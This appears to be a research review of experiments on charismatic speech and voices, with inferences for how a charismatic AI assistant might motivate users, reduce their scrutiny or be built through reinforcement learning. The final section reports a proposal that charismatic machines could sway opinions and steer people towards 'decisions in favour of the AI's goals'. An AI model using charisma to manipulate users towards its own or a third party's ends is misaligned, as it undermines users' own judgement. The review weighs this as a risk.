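The first experiment also included a group that heard no speech and contributed 7.9 points on average. Workers who heard the charismatic speech contributed clearly more than this group (p = 0.023), but not clearly more than those who heard the plain version of the same appeal. The comparison with the plain version is the relevant one for a developer choosing between two styles.

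The hospital donation raised contributions to almost the same level after both speeches, although the model had predicted that a stronger moral cause would increase the effect of charisma. The results better fit its other prediction, that charisma has a larger effect when players care more about what the rest of the group does. In the experiment where players watched together, which was meant to make them feel like a group, the charismatic speech raised contributions by about 19%.

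Most of this gap opened after the first round. In that round the two groups contributed 16.7 and 15.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and the gap became statistically clear only from the third round. The researchers also asked players what they expected others to contribute. Before the first round, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly, which counts against the idea in Hermalin's theory that people respond to charisma because they think it will sway everyone else. The researchers think that hearing the speech together gave the players a shared identity, which helped them keep contributing when others held back.

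That guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The three experiments were run at different times, and a direct test did not clearly show that charisma had a larger effect in the third than in the second (p = 0.099). Contributions varied so much between groups that the first two experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. Across all three experiments combined, the charismatic speeches raised contributions by 1.2 points out of 20 (p = 0.060 in one analysis and 0.029 in another). So there is some evidence of a small overall effect, and weaker evidence that being with other people makes it larger.

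None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so applying their results to one is an inference. Someone using an assistant is usually alone, as the students were in the first two experiments. If much of the effect depends on listening together, a charismatic reply in a private chat should motivate people less than the Birmingham speech did. The same team found no effect when it added charismatic tactics to short written messages.

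This inference is uncertain. The players had to sacrifice their own earnings for a group, while a student who asks for help with an exam already wants to pass and needs no shared identity to want that. An assistant can also fit its encouragement to one person and repeat it every day, whereas the actors gave a single speech to everyone. The Birmingham workers listened together but worked at home, so any effect of the group must have lasted after they left it.

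### Two attempts with video

In *Datasets and materials*, Meslec, Curseu and colleagues (2020) published the data from two attempts to repeat the Birmingham result without a live speaker. Their article, *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* (2020), reports that in the first attempt, with 118 participants, performance-based pay again increased output, but the charismatic speech, now on video, had no detectable effect.

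For the second attempt, the researchers recruited more people, 274, and made sure that they shared a culture with the people the charity helped. They reasoned that an appeal to values needs listeners who hold those values. This time both the speech and the pay improved performance, and the researchers found no sign that the speech worked better or worse for people who could also earn a bonus. The Birmingham experiment could not have tested this, because nobody there got both the charismatic speech and the piece rate.

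Hausfeld lists the effect of charisma on behaviour as 0.14 in the first attempt and 0.93 in the second, compared with 0.48 in Birmingham. The increase between the two attempts is surprisingly large, and a larger sample doesn't explain it, since that makes an effect easier to detect but not bigger. The shared culture may be the reason, or much of the increase may be chance, since 118 people are too few to rule out an effect as large as Birmingham's. It is hard to tell because the team changed the sample and the cause together. If the cultural explanation is right, it matters for assistants, because their users come from many cultures and would often not share the values in a ready-made appeal.

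Meslec and colleagues also conclude that charisma improved performance through vision, the part of leadership that involves describing where the effort is meant to lead. Their analysis used the random assignment of speeches, which is better than correlating ratings with output. But the method works only if the analysis included every route by which the speech affected performance, and a charismatic speech changes many things at once.

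### Two dollars for food banks

Hausfeld tested more people, who watched a speech online, with money at stake instead of work. Four experiments, each with about 250 American adults, used a five-minute video appeal for Feeding America, a national network of food banks. Each viewer saw a standard or a charismatic speech, delivered by a man or a woman. The speeches gave similar facts, but the charismatic one included a veteran named Harold who could barely pay for food, and said a good deal about fighting on the front lines of hunger. Two coders found 33 and 45 tactics in it, and 1 and 12 in the standard speech, so both found a large gap even though they clearly had different standards.

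Afterwards, the researchers offered viewers a $2 bonus and said they could keep it or give some or all of it to the charity. (In fact, everyone received the full bonus, and the researchers donated the amounts viewers chose to give.) About half gave something, and the average gift was 69 cents.

Hausfeld then averaged the results of the experiments in a meta-analysis. Splitting each experiment by the speaker's gender gave eight samples with 1,002 people in total. The charismatic speech increased donations with an effect size of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.19), which would be about ten cents a person. Because Hausfeld planned the meta-analysis before running the experiments and included all of them, it avoids the usual worry that studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

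The estimate is probably too high, though. When Hausfeld analyzed all the viewers together, the charismatic speech made no detectable difference to donations (p = 0.289). The correlation between the type of speech and the amount given was 0.03, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.06, or five cents. Because the four experiments were nearly equal in size, averaging their results should give roughly the same answer as pooling their participants. Hausfeld lists a positive effect for each experiment, but if all four had been positive, the pooled effect would have been about twice as large. Most likely, viewers in at least one experiment gave less after the charismatic speech, and the meta-analysis counted the decrease as an increase. The confidence interval is also only about half as wide as expected for a thousand people in two groups.

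In the pooled data, the charismatic speech may have raised donations slightly or not at all. This is roughly what one would expect from the Lausanne experiments for people watching alone, although giving away part of a small bonus is quite different from spending an evening stuffing envelopes. Yet viewers rated the charismatic speakers as better able to influence others, and this difference was clear in the pooled data.

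## Whether people think less critically about a charismatic speaker

A charismatic speech may make listeners believe more of what they hear, including the parts that are wrong, even if it doesn't make them give more money. If charisma makes people check claims less, a charismatic assistant's mistakes would do more harm than a plain one's.

*The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion* (Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues, 2022) describes the minimal cognitive effort hypothesis, which holds that people save themselves the effort of checking claims by relying on someone who seems to know. According to the hypothesis, listeners take a charismatic speaker's metaphors and gestures as signs of competence and reliability, and so pay less attention to the content. They should therefore remember fewer details, miss more errors and agree more readily. The hypothesis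 draws partly on Dan Sperber's "guru effect", in which people accept a claim they don't fully understand because they think highly of the person who made it.

Checking less is often reasonable. A patient with a good doctor would waste a lot of time looking up every piece of advice. But checking less because of a speaker's manner only works if that manner is a fair indication of reliability, and a language model's manner isn't.

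### Believers in a brain scanner

The best-known support for the hypothesis comes from Schjoedt and colleagues (2011), in *The power of charisma*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to brain activity, to study Christian and secular participants while someone prayed for them. They tested how participants' assumptions about the speakers' abilities changed the response. When the Christians listened to speakers they believed could heal people, activity fell in the medial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. These regions help with planning, self-control and thinking about other people.

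Some writers have drawn bold conclusions from this result. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a review of research on religion and the brain, describes it as a "suspension of critical evaluation" and likens it to hypnosis. *The Anatomy of Charisma*, in Nautilus, claims more generally that charismatic people "can shut down our rational minds".

The scans are weak evidence for either statement. The same brain regions are involved in many kinds of thinking, so lower activity could mean that the Christians were checking less, were relaxed, were absorbed in the prayer, or had stopped wondering what to make of the speaker. A prayer also contains few claims that a listener could check. To show that judgement got worse, researchers would need to give people a task they can get wrong, because lower brain activity is not itself a mistake.

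The study also concerns a different kind of charisma from the twelve tactics. The response depended on what listeners believed about a speaker's powers, which is closer to Weber's idea of a gift than to a way of talking. The closest parallel for an assistant might be a user who already believes the assistant is superhumanly clever, whatever its writing style. The Christians already held their faith before the experiment, so they may have differed from the secular group in many other ways.

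### Four mistakes in a speech about climate change

Engelbert and colleagues gave listeners tasks with right and wrong answers. Their paper is a registered report, so the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. This makes it hard to bury a disappointing finding or to invent a hypothesis afterwards to fit the data. For each of two studies, an actor and an actress recorded a charismatic and a neutral speech about climate change, and each participant watched one of the videos online.

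In the first study, the charismatic speech had 58 tactics in 92 sentences, a density of 0.63, and the neutral one had 12 in 88 (0.14). The gap is about as wide as in Birmingham, although both speeches had a lower density than their counterparts there. The two coders agreed poorly at first on which tactics were which and settled their differences afterwards. But students in a separate pilot study rated the charismatic versions higher on qualities such as "inspiring" and "warm", by about 0.7 standard deviations for the first study and 1.0 for the second, so they did notice the difference in manner.

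The first study had 100 participants, about three-quarters of them women, with an average age of 24. Each speech contained four false statements, such as that fossil fuels include oil, coal and wind, or that the weather cannot change from hour to hour. Afterwards, participants saw each false statement beside a true version (oil, coal and gas), picked the one they had heard, and said whether their choice was true. They scored only if they chose the false statement and recognised that it was false.

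Each group of 50 people had 200 chances to catch a mistake. Those who watched a charismatic speaker caught 65, and those who watched a neutral speaker caught 69. The difference is tiny and could easily be random.

Most failures occurred because participants misremembered what the speaker had said. They remembered hearing the false version in only 151 of 400 cases, when picking at random would have given about 200. Many may have corrected the speaker in their heads without noticing, or assumed afterwards that the speaker must have said the sensible thing. When participants did remember a false statement, they usually knew it was false, in 65 of 74 cases after the charismatic speech and 69 of 77 after the neutral one. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing judgement separately from memory, and charisma made almost no difference. However, people may have remembered these statements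 because they noticed at the time that something was wrong.

The second task tested memory for 15 true statements from the speech, mixed with 15 similar ones that the speaker had not used. This time, as the researchers had predicted, participants did worse after a charismatic speech. They sorted 62% of the statements correctly, compared with 66% after a neutral speech, a difference of about one statement in 30.

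The second study measured agreement and generosity in 140 participants. They reread 20 true statements from the speech and said whether each one persuaded them. The speaker had asked them to donate to an environmental group at their university, and they decided how much of their €8 payment to give.

The table gives the results of both studies. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common after the charismatic speech. The intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the paper, show which effects fit the data reasonably well.

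| Outcome | Neutral speech | Charismatic speech | Effect of charisma (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements caught | 34.5% | 32.5% | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.51 to 1.60) | 0.73 |
| Statements correctly sorted as heard or not heard | 66% | 62% | Odds ratio 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.036 |
| True statements found persuasive | about 60% | 56% | Odds ratio 0.75 (0.42 to 1.32) | 0.33 |
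| Average donation | €2.79 | €2.40 | €0.38 less (€1.36 less to €0.60 more) | 0.45 |

### What these results can rule out

A result that could be due to chance doesn't prove that charisma has no effect. With 50 people in each group, a study has about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect (0.2) and about a 70% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5). Engelbert and colleagues acknowledge their samples were probably too small, because they had planned for a larger effect than they were likely to find.

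The data are consistent with listeners catching anywhere from about 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to about 9 points more when the speaker is charismatic. If the true effect were at the bad end of that range, listeners would miss more than a third of the mistakes they normally catch. The study can't rule that out, and it would matter a great deal for an assistant that millions of people consult. A much larger effect, such as listeners catching almost nothing, is unlikely given the data.

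The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For error detection, the data were 1.49 times as likely if charisma had no effect as if it had one. The researchers treat any Bayes factor below 3 as weak evidence.

The results on persuasion and donations are more informative, because both averages were lower after the charismatic speech. Even the most favourable ends of those ranges allow a gain of only about 0.2 standard deviations. So in this setting, charisma probably didn't make people much more agreeable or generous. But nearly everyone in the study already believed in climate change and most were concerned about it, so there was little left to persuade them of. Someone told that carbon dioxide traps heat may say the statement didn't persuade them simply because they already knew it. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether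 charisma can change a listener's mind. Experiments with chatbots that argue for a position test that more directly.

Only the memory result supports the hypothesis, and it is fragile. When the researchers adjusted for participants' sex and environmental concern, the p-value rose from 0.036 to 0.050, and it rose slightly further in several checks that left out a few people. The two studies tested four main outcomes, and even if charisma affected none of them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be nearly one in five.

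If the effect is real, it has at least two explanations. Listeners may have put in less effort, as the hypothesis predicts. Or they may have put in the same effort but directed it to other parts of the speech, since the charismatic version had stories and rhetorical questions as well as the facts they were tested on. The researchers kept charismatic tactics out of the tested facts so that emotional wording would not affect how well people remembered them, but they did not ask what participants remembered of the stories. If the second explanation is right, it would be a reason for an assistant to use the tactics on the points that users need to remember.

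The researchers also found a pattern they had not predicted. Participants caught fewer mistakes when the actress was charismatic than when she was not (28% against 42%), but more when the actor was charismatic (37% against 27%). The p-value for this contrast was 0.027, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons. With only one actor and one actress, it is also impossible to tell whether the pattern comes from the speaker's sex or from other differences between those two people.

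### When a charismatic leader contradicts himself

Charisma might also increase attention, since people tend to look longer at leaders and other high-status members of a group. A second paper, *The influence of charismatic leadership on followers' attentional processes* (Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues, 2025), tested both this prediction and the nearly opposite one by measuring how people read a leader's messages and whether they noticed when the leader went back on an earlier position.

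In the first experiment, 32 people watched short clips of an actor introduced as the head of an environmental company. He was charismatic in some clips and plain in others. After each clip, a camera tracked participants' eyes as they read five passages supposedly from his speeches. Half of the 100 passages contained a sentence that contradicted his views. For example, one called government action to preserve the environment "annoying", while the consistent version called it "responsible".

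Participants spent slightly longer on a passage after a charismatic clip (about 34.0 seconds) than after a plain one (32.6 seconds; p = 0.009), whereas reduced effort would predict less time. The difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers left out two people who were neutral about the environment. Contradictions in a passage made people look longer at the word that didn't fit and reread the text more often, whichever style the leader had used.

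The second experiment had 1,729 British participants, who each watched one 35-second clip and then read one passage, a sentence at a time. The key sentence described the health effects of climate change as either "underrated" or "overrated". After a plain clip, participants took 3.4 seconds to read the consistent version and 4.1 seconds to read the contradiction. After a charismatic clip, they took 3.4 and 4.9 seconds. So charisma may have made the contradiction more surprising, perhaps because readers had formed a firmer idea of what the leader believed. But the evidence for this is weak, because the p-value was 0.089 or 0.029, depending on which reader characteristics the analysis accounted for, and 0.056 after the researchers removed extreme reading times as planned.

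People's ratings of how convincing the passage was are more relevant to judgement, and this result is much firmer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the contradiction lowered the average rating from 4.14 to 3.96 after a charismatic clip, and from 4.15 to 3.94 after a plain one. Charisma didn't make the message more convincing overall, and it didn't clearly protect the leader when he contradicted himself. With so many participants, an overall effect of charisma of even a tenth of a standard deviation would be hard to reconcile with the data. The eye-tracking experiment showed the same pattern.

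This is good evidence against the idea that charisma stops people from thinking critically, at least in this situation. But the mistake was fairly easy to spot, because participants mostly cared about the environment and needed no special knowledge to see that the sentence clashed with the leader's stated views. An assistant's error is more likely to be a wrong dose or a misremembered law in a reply that otherwise makes sense. The passages also contained almost no charismatic tactics, so the experiments tested whether a charismatic first impression carries over to plain text. A charismatic assistant would use those tactics in the same sentences as its mistakes.

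One result does fit the hypothesis. When Engelbert and colleagues asked participants whether they would like to read and rate another text, about 75% agreed after the charismatic clip and 80% after the plain one (p = 0.007). The researchers found this puzzling and suggest that people saw the charismatic leader as competent enough to write good messages without their help. If so, participants were leaving the checking to him, but they may instead have just been tired of the topic.

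### Dr. Fox and the fluent lecturer

Education researchers have studied this problem for longer, because universities ask students to rate their lecturers and want to know what the ratings mean. Their studies examine expressive or fluent delivery, which overlaps with the nonverbal part of charisma, but none used the twelve tactics.

*The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes the most famous case, a lecture from 1973. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor and introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on game theory in medical education with warmth, humour and a fine voice. Both the lecture and his answers to questions were nonsense, full of contradictions and references to unrelated subjects. He spoke to three audiences, 55 people in all, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators. Each audience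 gave more favourable than unfavourable responses, and nobody recognised the hoax.

It is a wonderful story but a poor experiment. Nobody gave the same nonsense in a dull voice, so the audience's approval could have come from the impressive title, from politeness, or from the assumption that game theory is supposed to be hard to follow. Nor did the researchers test what people had learned. (It's hard to see what the right answers would have been.)

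Ware and a colleague, Williams, then ran controlled versions that varied the amount of content and the expressiveness of the delivery separately. In a 1975 experiment whose abstract Discover reprinted, 207 students rated a lecture and took a 26-question test. Students who saw an expressive lecture gave higher ratings and did better on the test, so the delivery seems to have helped them learn. Students also did better when the lecture covered more content. But the amount of content affected their ratings only when the delivery was dull. When the lecturer was expressive, students were about as satisfied with little content as with a lot.

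According to Knight, Williams and Ware also found in 1976 that ratings of expressive lectures did not vary with how much the lecturer had covered or how much the students had learned. Their design was larger, with three levels of content and two of expressiveness, and they told some students about the test before the lecture and others only afterwards.

In more recent studies, students judge their own learning. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, describe a 2013 experiment with a one-minute video in which the instructor either faced the camera and spoke smoothly or hunched over her notes and stumbled through the same script. Students rated her 4.2 out of 5 on average in the fluent version and 1.5 in the other. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as they actually remembered, while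 the others predicted their scores fairly accurately. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

A study with a more realistic lesson only partly replicated this apparent illusion of learning. Carpenter and colleagues made a 22-minute lecture with slides and animations and varied only the instructor's voice, which was either calm and confident or hesitant and full of "ums". The table gives the results for the 70 students who took a test straight afterwards.

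| Measure | Fluent voice | Hesitant voice |
|---|---|---|
| Score students predicted | 62% | 62% |
| Actual score | 66% | 65% |
| How well students felt they had learned (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 2.62 |

Students rated the fluent instructor's overall effectiveness much higher, with an effect size of 1.26, but neither their confidence nor their learning changed noticeably. The slides probably gave them a better basis for their confidence than the voice did. In a further experiment, which tested students a day later, those who heard the fluent instructor and based their confidence on the instructor were more likely to be overconfident. So a polished manner seems to mislead people mainly when they use it as evidence.

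Researchers still disagree about whether a lecturer's fluency affects how much students learn. The abstract of *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) states that fluency often inflates students' sense of having learned but has no effect on how much they learn. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, conclude that it can affect both, which fits the 1975 result better. The fluency studies also compare a competent performance with a bad one. Almost any modern language model writes smoothly, so neither a plain assistant nor a charismatic one is really equivalent to the hesitant instructor.

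### Liking the speaker and judging the message

Delivery often has large, easily detected effects on opinions of a speaker, but its effects on judgement are small, inconsistent or absent. None of these experiments shows charisma leading listeners to accept a false claim they would otherwise have rejected. Charisma could still reduce scrutiny when people lack the knowledge to judge the content or have little other information. The wind-energy test by Tskhay and colleagues fits this possibility only loosely, because it merely correlated speakers' influence scores with how persuasive the weak argument seemed.

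A good test would give people plausible errors that they could catch with some effort, let them look things up, and compare how often they checked a charismatic source and a plain one. Engelbert and colleagues tested statements that most people know to be false, and the lecture experiments measured what students remembered. Neither task closely resembles deciding whether to rely on an assistant's answer about a medicine or a contract.

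The lecture experiments raise a more immediate problem for developers, because preference training depends on the kind of ratings that Williams and Ware collected. If an expressive style makes raters less sensitive to content, the training could favour lively answers that leave out half of what the user needs. This inference from lectures to chatbots may not hold, since a rater comparing two replies side by side may notice an omission that a student hearing one lecture would miss. Testing content separately would still help to catch the problem. In the 1975 experiment, students who saw the lectures with less content did worse on the 26 questions, even though the expressive versions had left them just as satisfied.

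## Charisma in text, on video and in machine voices

The actor in Birmingham stood in front of the workers and could use all twelve charismatic leadership tactics at once, but an AI assistant usually reaches people as text or a synthetic voice. Several researchers have tested whether the tactics still work at a distance, mainly because so many people now take instructions from a manager they rarely meet. A group in Denmark has also given machines charismatic voices.

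### From the room to the screen

Ernst, Banks and colleagues ran one face-to-face experiment and five virtual ones for *Virtual charismatic leadership and signaling theory* (2021). In each, participants did a task after a leader spoke to them with or without charismatic tactics. The face-to-face experiment had 121 participants in the United States. The virtual ones had 128 in the United States, 134 in Austria, 137 in France, 128 in India and 124 in Mexico. The researchers then averaged their results with those of earlier experiments.

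| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in person | 4 | 0.52 |
| Performance in virtual settings | 6 | 0.01 |
| Performance in all settings | 10 | 0.21 |
| Work on an extra task in all settings | 6 | 0.19 |

The in-person effect is about as large as the one in Birmingham, while the virtual effect is practically zero. Estimates from the separate virtual experiments ran from −0.25 to 0.17. An experiment with about 130 people can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction, so the negative estimates don't show that charisma backfires in some countries. Six experiments of that size would scatter roughly this widely even if the tactics made no difference anywhere. Together, the five new virtual experiments had 651 participants, enough to make an average effect above 0.2 unlikely, though a smaller benefit is still possible.

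The result for the extra task is a little more encouraging. It comes from six experiments, and the team itself ran six, five of them virtual. If these are the same six, the tactics may have made people slightly more willing to do work beyond the main task, even on a screen.

The channel may not be the only reason for the drop from 0.52 to 0.01. *An examination of the effects of charismatic leadership on follower performance* (Ernst, 2020), a dissertation with the same pattern of results, used different speeches and tasks in the two settings. A weaker speech or a duller task could have produced some of the difference. To isolate the channel, researchers would have to give the same speech live to some people and on video to others, then have everyone do the same task in the same place.

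Where people work may matter too. In *Charisma in the gig economy*, Nieken (2021) points out that Meslec and colleagues found an effect of a video recording of a charismatic speaker on participants who did the task on site. Perhaps the speaker can be absent as long as people work among others.

On screen, charisma seems to improve impressions of a speaker more reliably than it increases effort. In Ernst's dissertation, people who watched a charismatic leader on video rated the leader as more competent, more leader-like and better able to influence others, although the charismatic tactics had not improved performance in the virtual experiment. When Ernst and colleagues tested such ratings with 129 people, the results were mixed, but some ratings were again higher. Hausfeld's viewers thought the charismatic speakers more influential but did not clearly give more to the food banks.

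### One job, three channels

Nieken designed a field experiment to compare text, audio and video. It took place in the gig economy, where people do short paid jobs through an online platform and usually never meet the person who pays them. The workers got either a neutral or a charismatic message in one of the three formats.

Workers who received a neutral message produced less after a video than after text or audio. When the message was charismatic, output did not differ significantly between the three channels. Workers produced more after the charismatic video than after the neutral one, and charismatic tactics made more difference on video than in text or audio.

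This is some of the better evidence that charisma can work through a screen, but the neutral video did worse than the neutral text, so the charismatic video may mostly have fixed a problem that video introduced. Viewers of the neutral video see a speaker who looks and sounds indifferent, whereas readers can imagine any tone of voice behind a plain message. The charismatic video's advantage over a dull one doesn't show whether it beats plain text, which is what an employer who already sends text would want to know. For an assistant, the result is a stronger reason to avoid a lifeless face or voice than to rewrite text replies.

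A follow-up study tested whether questionnaires could have predicted these outcomes. People rated the charismatic messages higher for charisma on the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, but the ratings did not predict how much the workers produced. So a developer who chose the version of an assistant that test users found most charismatic could end up with one that motivates people no better than the others.

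### When only the words are left

There is less evidence on writing alone. *How (not) to motivate online workers* (Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments in an online labour market. Nieken, one of the researchers, cites them as showing that a charismatic written message can improve gig workers' performance.

The Birmingham experiment used a public goods game like the ones in Lausanne, but adding charismatic tactics to written messages had no effect on contributions. Students wrote messages urging other players to contribute to the common pool, and earned a share of whatever the players put in. Some players read the original messages, and others read versions that the researchers had rewritten to add the tactics.

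This is quite close to training an assistant to phrase the same advice more charismatically, though the situation was less similar. As in the other games, players had to give up money to contribute. The writers also stood to gain from contributions, so readers who knew this had good reason to discount even a well-phrased appeal. The researchers regard the study as substantively different from their experiments with speeches.

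An overview of remote leadership from IZA World of Labor, a site that summarises economic research for policymakers, describes the evidence on rhetorical techniques in writing as mixed. It is fairly positive about charisma in remote work as a whole, which it says can raise output considerably at no extra wage cost. But output can fall when leaders use single techniques without much thought, when they refer to a worker's earlier good performance, or when the words, delivery and channel don't fit together.

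If that holds for assistants, a few scattered metaphors could be worse than none, and a flat synthetic voice could do worse reading a rousing reply than a plain one. But these are guesses based on gig workers, who receive a task from someone who pays them. An assistant's users set the task themselves and can stop reading whenever they like.

### A face that isn't human

People may respond differently to gestures and facial expressions when an animated character makes them. *Perceiving Charisma Through Avatars and Humans*, a master's thesis (vom Kolke, 2025), tested this with 137 participants, who each watched a human leader or an AI-generated avatar give a charismatic or a neutral speech. Participants rated the human leaders as significantly more charismatic and more trustworthy than the avatars. The participants' personalities did not detectably affect this difference.

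In the statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for part of the avatars' lower charisma ratings. That explanation is plausible but hard to establish, because the same people rated trust and charisma at the same time. They may have trusted the avatars less because they found them uninspiring.

The four groups were also small, at about 34 people each, and participants had no task to do after the speech. Comparing a human with an avatar is of limited use to developers, who can't replace an assistant with a person and have to choose between a charismatic avatar and a plain one. The 2025 avatars may also have had visible flaws that later ones lack, in which case the gap would shrink even if the avatars said the same things.

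### Robots that talk like Steve Jobs

In *Speech Melody Matters*, Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. They varied only how a robot spoke, not what it said, so their experiments concern one component of charisma, the animated voice. They modeled the robot's speech on Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg, whom earlier research had placed near opposite ends of the scale for charismatic speech.

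The researchers generated sentences with an ordinary speech synthesiser and edited each by hand into two versions. In the Jobs version, the voice was faster, higher and louder, with a wider range of pitch, shorter pauses, fewer hesitations and more emphasis on important words. The Zuckerberg version was slower and more halting. Neither version sounded like the man it imitated, since both used the same underlying voice. But when 13 people watched videos of the two men and then heard short samples, they matched 82% of the Jobs samples and 69% of the Zuckerberg samples to the right speaker.

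Three experiments followed, each with a different robot. In the first, a small robot on video asked people to fill in the longer of two questionnaires, though both were the same length. In the second, two small robots beside a screen, one using each voice, recommended competing sights for an imaginary trip to Paris, and participants chose between them seven times. In the third, a large service robot lectured students about healthy living, and the researchers later offered them a bowl of fruit and sweets.

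| What the robot wanted | Participants | Did so with the Jobs-style voice | Did so with the Zuckerberg-style voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the longer questionnaire | 209 | 79% | 72% |
| Visit the sight it recommended | 15 | 59% of choices | 41% of choices |
| Take fruit instead of sweets | 31 | 44% | 33% |

All three differences favour the livelier voice, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the differences for the questionnaire and the fruit could easily be due to chance. The fruit result was seven students out of 16 against five out of 15. The service robot also offered to measure the students' blood pressure and recommended taking the stairs, but everyone accepted the measurement and everyone whose route the researchers noted took the stairs, so neither test could show whether the voice made a difference.

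For the Paris trip, Fischer and colleagues report a significant result (p = 0.043), but their test statistic (t = 2.11, with 15 participants) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. They also report an effect size of 1.1, though the usual calculation for people who hear both voices gives about 0.5. On average, participants followed the livelier robot on about four of the seven choices and the other robot on three.

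The researchers add that the questionnaire and fruit results are significant when combined, using a test that looks only for an effect in the expected direction (p = 0.03). Their percentages don't seem to support this. The percentages work out to 87 of 117 people doing what the Jobs-style robot wanted, compared with 83 of 123 for the other robot, and the same kind of test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.12.

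The researchers also did not test the synthesiser's normal voice, so they can't show whether the Jobs style helped or the halting style did harm. The studies of fluency had the same problem with their hesitant lecturer.

People's opinions of the robots changed more reliably. In all three experiments, they rated the robot with the Jobs-style voice as more enthusiastic, charming and passionate. But none of the experiments found a clear difference in how "persuasive" or "convincing" it seemed, even though the voice was chosen with persuasion in mind.

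Two earlier teams made a robot's voice more expressive and found that the robot was no more persuasive. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this was because the teams changed only the pitch, while charismatic speakers differ from others in many features at once. They also describe an experiment in which people more often took the advice of robots whose words conveyed expertise. Those robots expressed goodwill, mentioned their experience, gave their points in a logical order and used metaphors. Metaphor is a charismatic tactic, but expertise is a different source of influence, and the experiment did not test their effects separately.

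### Wrong turns in Sønderborg

Another Danish experiment tested whether a charismatic voice would make people follow bad instructions. Thirty residents of Sønderborg agreed to test what they believed was a new voice-only navigation system by driving from the town's marina to its university campus. The researchers were actually controlling the system remotely. About halfway through the trip, it began giving wrong directions, which got steadily worse until the driver could reach the campus only by making a U-turn.

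The system spoke with the tone of voice of either Jobs or Zuckerberg. Drivers who heard the Jobs-style voice followed the wrong directions for significantly longer before giving up. They also rated the system as better and more trustworthy and were more interested in buying it.

This is closer to overreliance than anything in the speech experiments of Engelbert and colleagues, whose listeners only had to notice false statements. The drivers had to act, and because they lived in the town, they could recognise that the directions were wrong. The livelier voice still kept them on the wrong route for longer. An assistant can also sound fluent when it is wrong, and its users often know much less about the subject than these drivers knew about their town.

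The experiment was small, and the drivers had agreed to test a product, so some may have followed directions they knew were wrong to see what the voice would do next. A more engaging voice might well increase that curiosity without increasing trust. Even then, the voice would have affected what people did for reasons unrelated to the quality of the directions. The experiment is worth repeating with several hundred people, a normal synthetic voice for comparison, and a question at each wrong turn about whether the driver still believes the system.

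### Thirty teams and a new chocolate bar

A lively voice might also help people do good work. For *Charismatic speech features in robot instructions enhance team creativity* (2023), Fucinato, Niebuhr and colleagues ran online workshops for 100 students in 30 teams in Denmark and Switzerland. A small robot gave the instructions on video. Each team spent three minutes writing down whatever a photo of a beach brought to mind, then seven minutes using those associations to invent chocolate products.

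The researchers again edited one synthetic voice into two versions. The charismatic version had a slightly higher pitch and a wider pitch range, sounded as if the speaker were smiling, and stressed four or five syllables a minute. The other was lower and flatter, without these stresses. Students found both voices clear and pleasant, so this comparison is fairer than one with a halting voice, but it again left out the synthesiser's original voice.

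The researchers scored each team's ideas in four ways. Teams earned originality points for ideas that few or no other teams had, averaging 26.6 with the charismatic voice and 18.4 with the flat one (p = 0.002). Elaboration, the amount of detail, averaged 10.0 and 7.3 (p = 0.035). The number of ideas and the number of different categories they covered did not clearly differ. If the result is real, teams with the charismatic voice developed their ideas further, which is arguably what a person wants from an assistant when brainstorming.

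However, the p-values overstate the evidence. Creativity was scored by team, but the analysis treated the 76 students as separate cases, so it counted most teams several times. With about 15 teams per voice and the same spread of scores, both p-values would be around 0.17. Fucinato and colleagues also saw no need for a second person to check the scoring, because the rules were mechanical. That seems fair for counting ideas but less so for judging how detailed an idea is.

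The students' questionnaire answers didn't all favor the charismatic voice. Those who heard it rated the robot as more enthusiastic and passionate, and considered their own ideas more novel and valuable. But those who heard the flat voice felt their team had been more resilient and were more inclined to think the robot would understand how they reasoned. Perhaps a calmer voice seems more suited to careful thought. With this many questions and only two voices, some differences would also appear by chance.

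Fucinato and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a robot's Jobs-style voice improved students' foreign-language learning, and another in which a more expressive robot voice led to better learning. Similarly, expressive delivery raised test scores in the 1975 lecture experiment. A lively voice may therefore help people concentrate on a task but also make them slower to abandon bad instructions, since both effects could come from paying more attention to the speaker and doing what the speaker asks.

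### A blueprint for charismatic machines

In 2023, Schuller and colleagues proposed two methods for building such qualities into machines. With the expert-based method, developers make the system produce features that research has linked to charisma, such as a certain pitch or rhythm. The edited robot voices are a simple, manual version of this method.

The learning-based method uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out different behaviours and repeats those that earn a reward. The reward could come from users who rate how charismatic the system seems, from a second program that recognises charisma, or from success at a task that benefits from charisma. Schuller and colleagues see it as an advantage that the system might discover charismatic behaviour no researcher has described. That is also a risk, because developers would find it hard to check for a technique they don't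 know exists. The method closely resembles preference training, except that the raters judge charisma instead of the general quality of a reply.

They suggested many uses. A charismatic machine could encourage patients to face something they are anxious about, hold students' attention, coach people, and keep remote teams together. It could also recruit staff, negotiate, persuade customers, and gather followers on social media to influence their opinions. In conversation, it might steer people towards "decisions in favour of the AI's goals". Some of these uses help the user and others influence people on someone else's behalf, but the same techniques would work for both.

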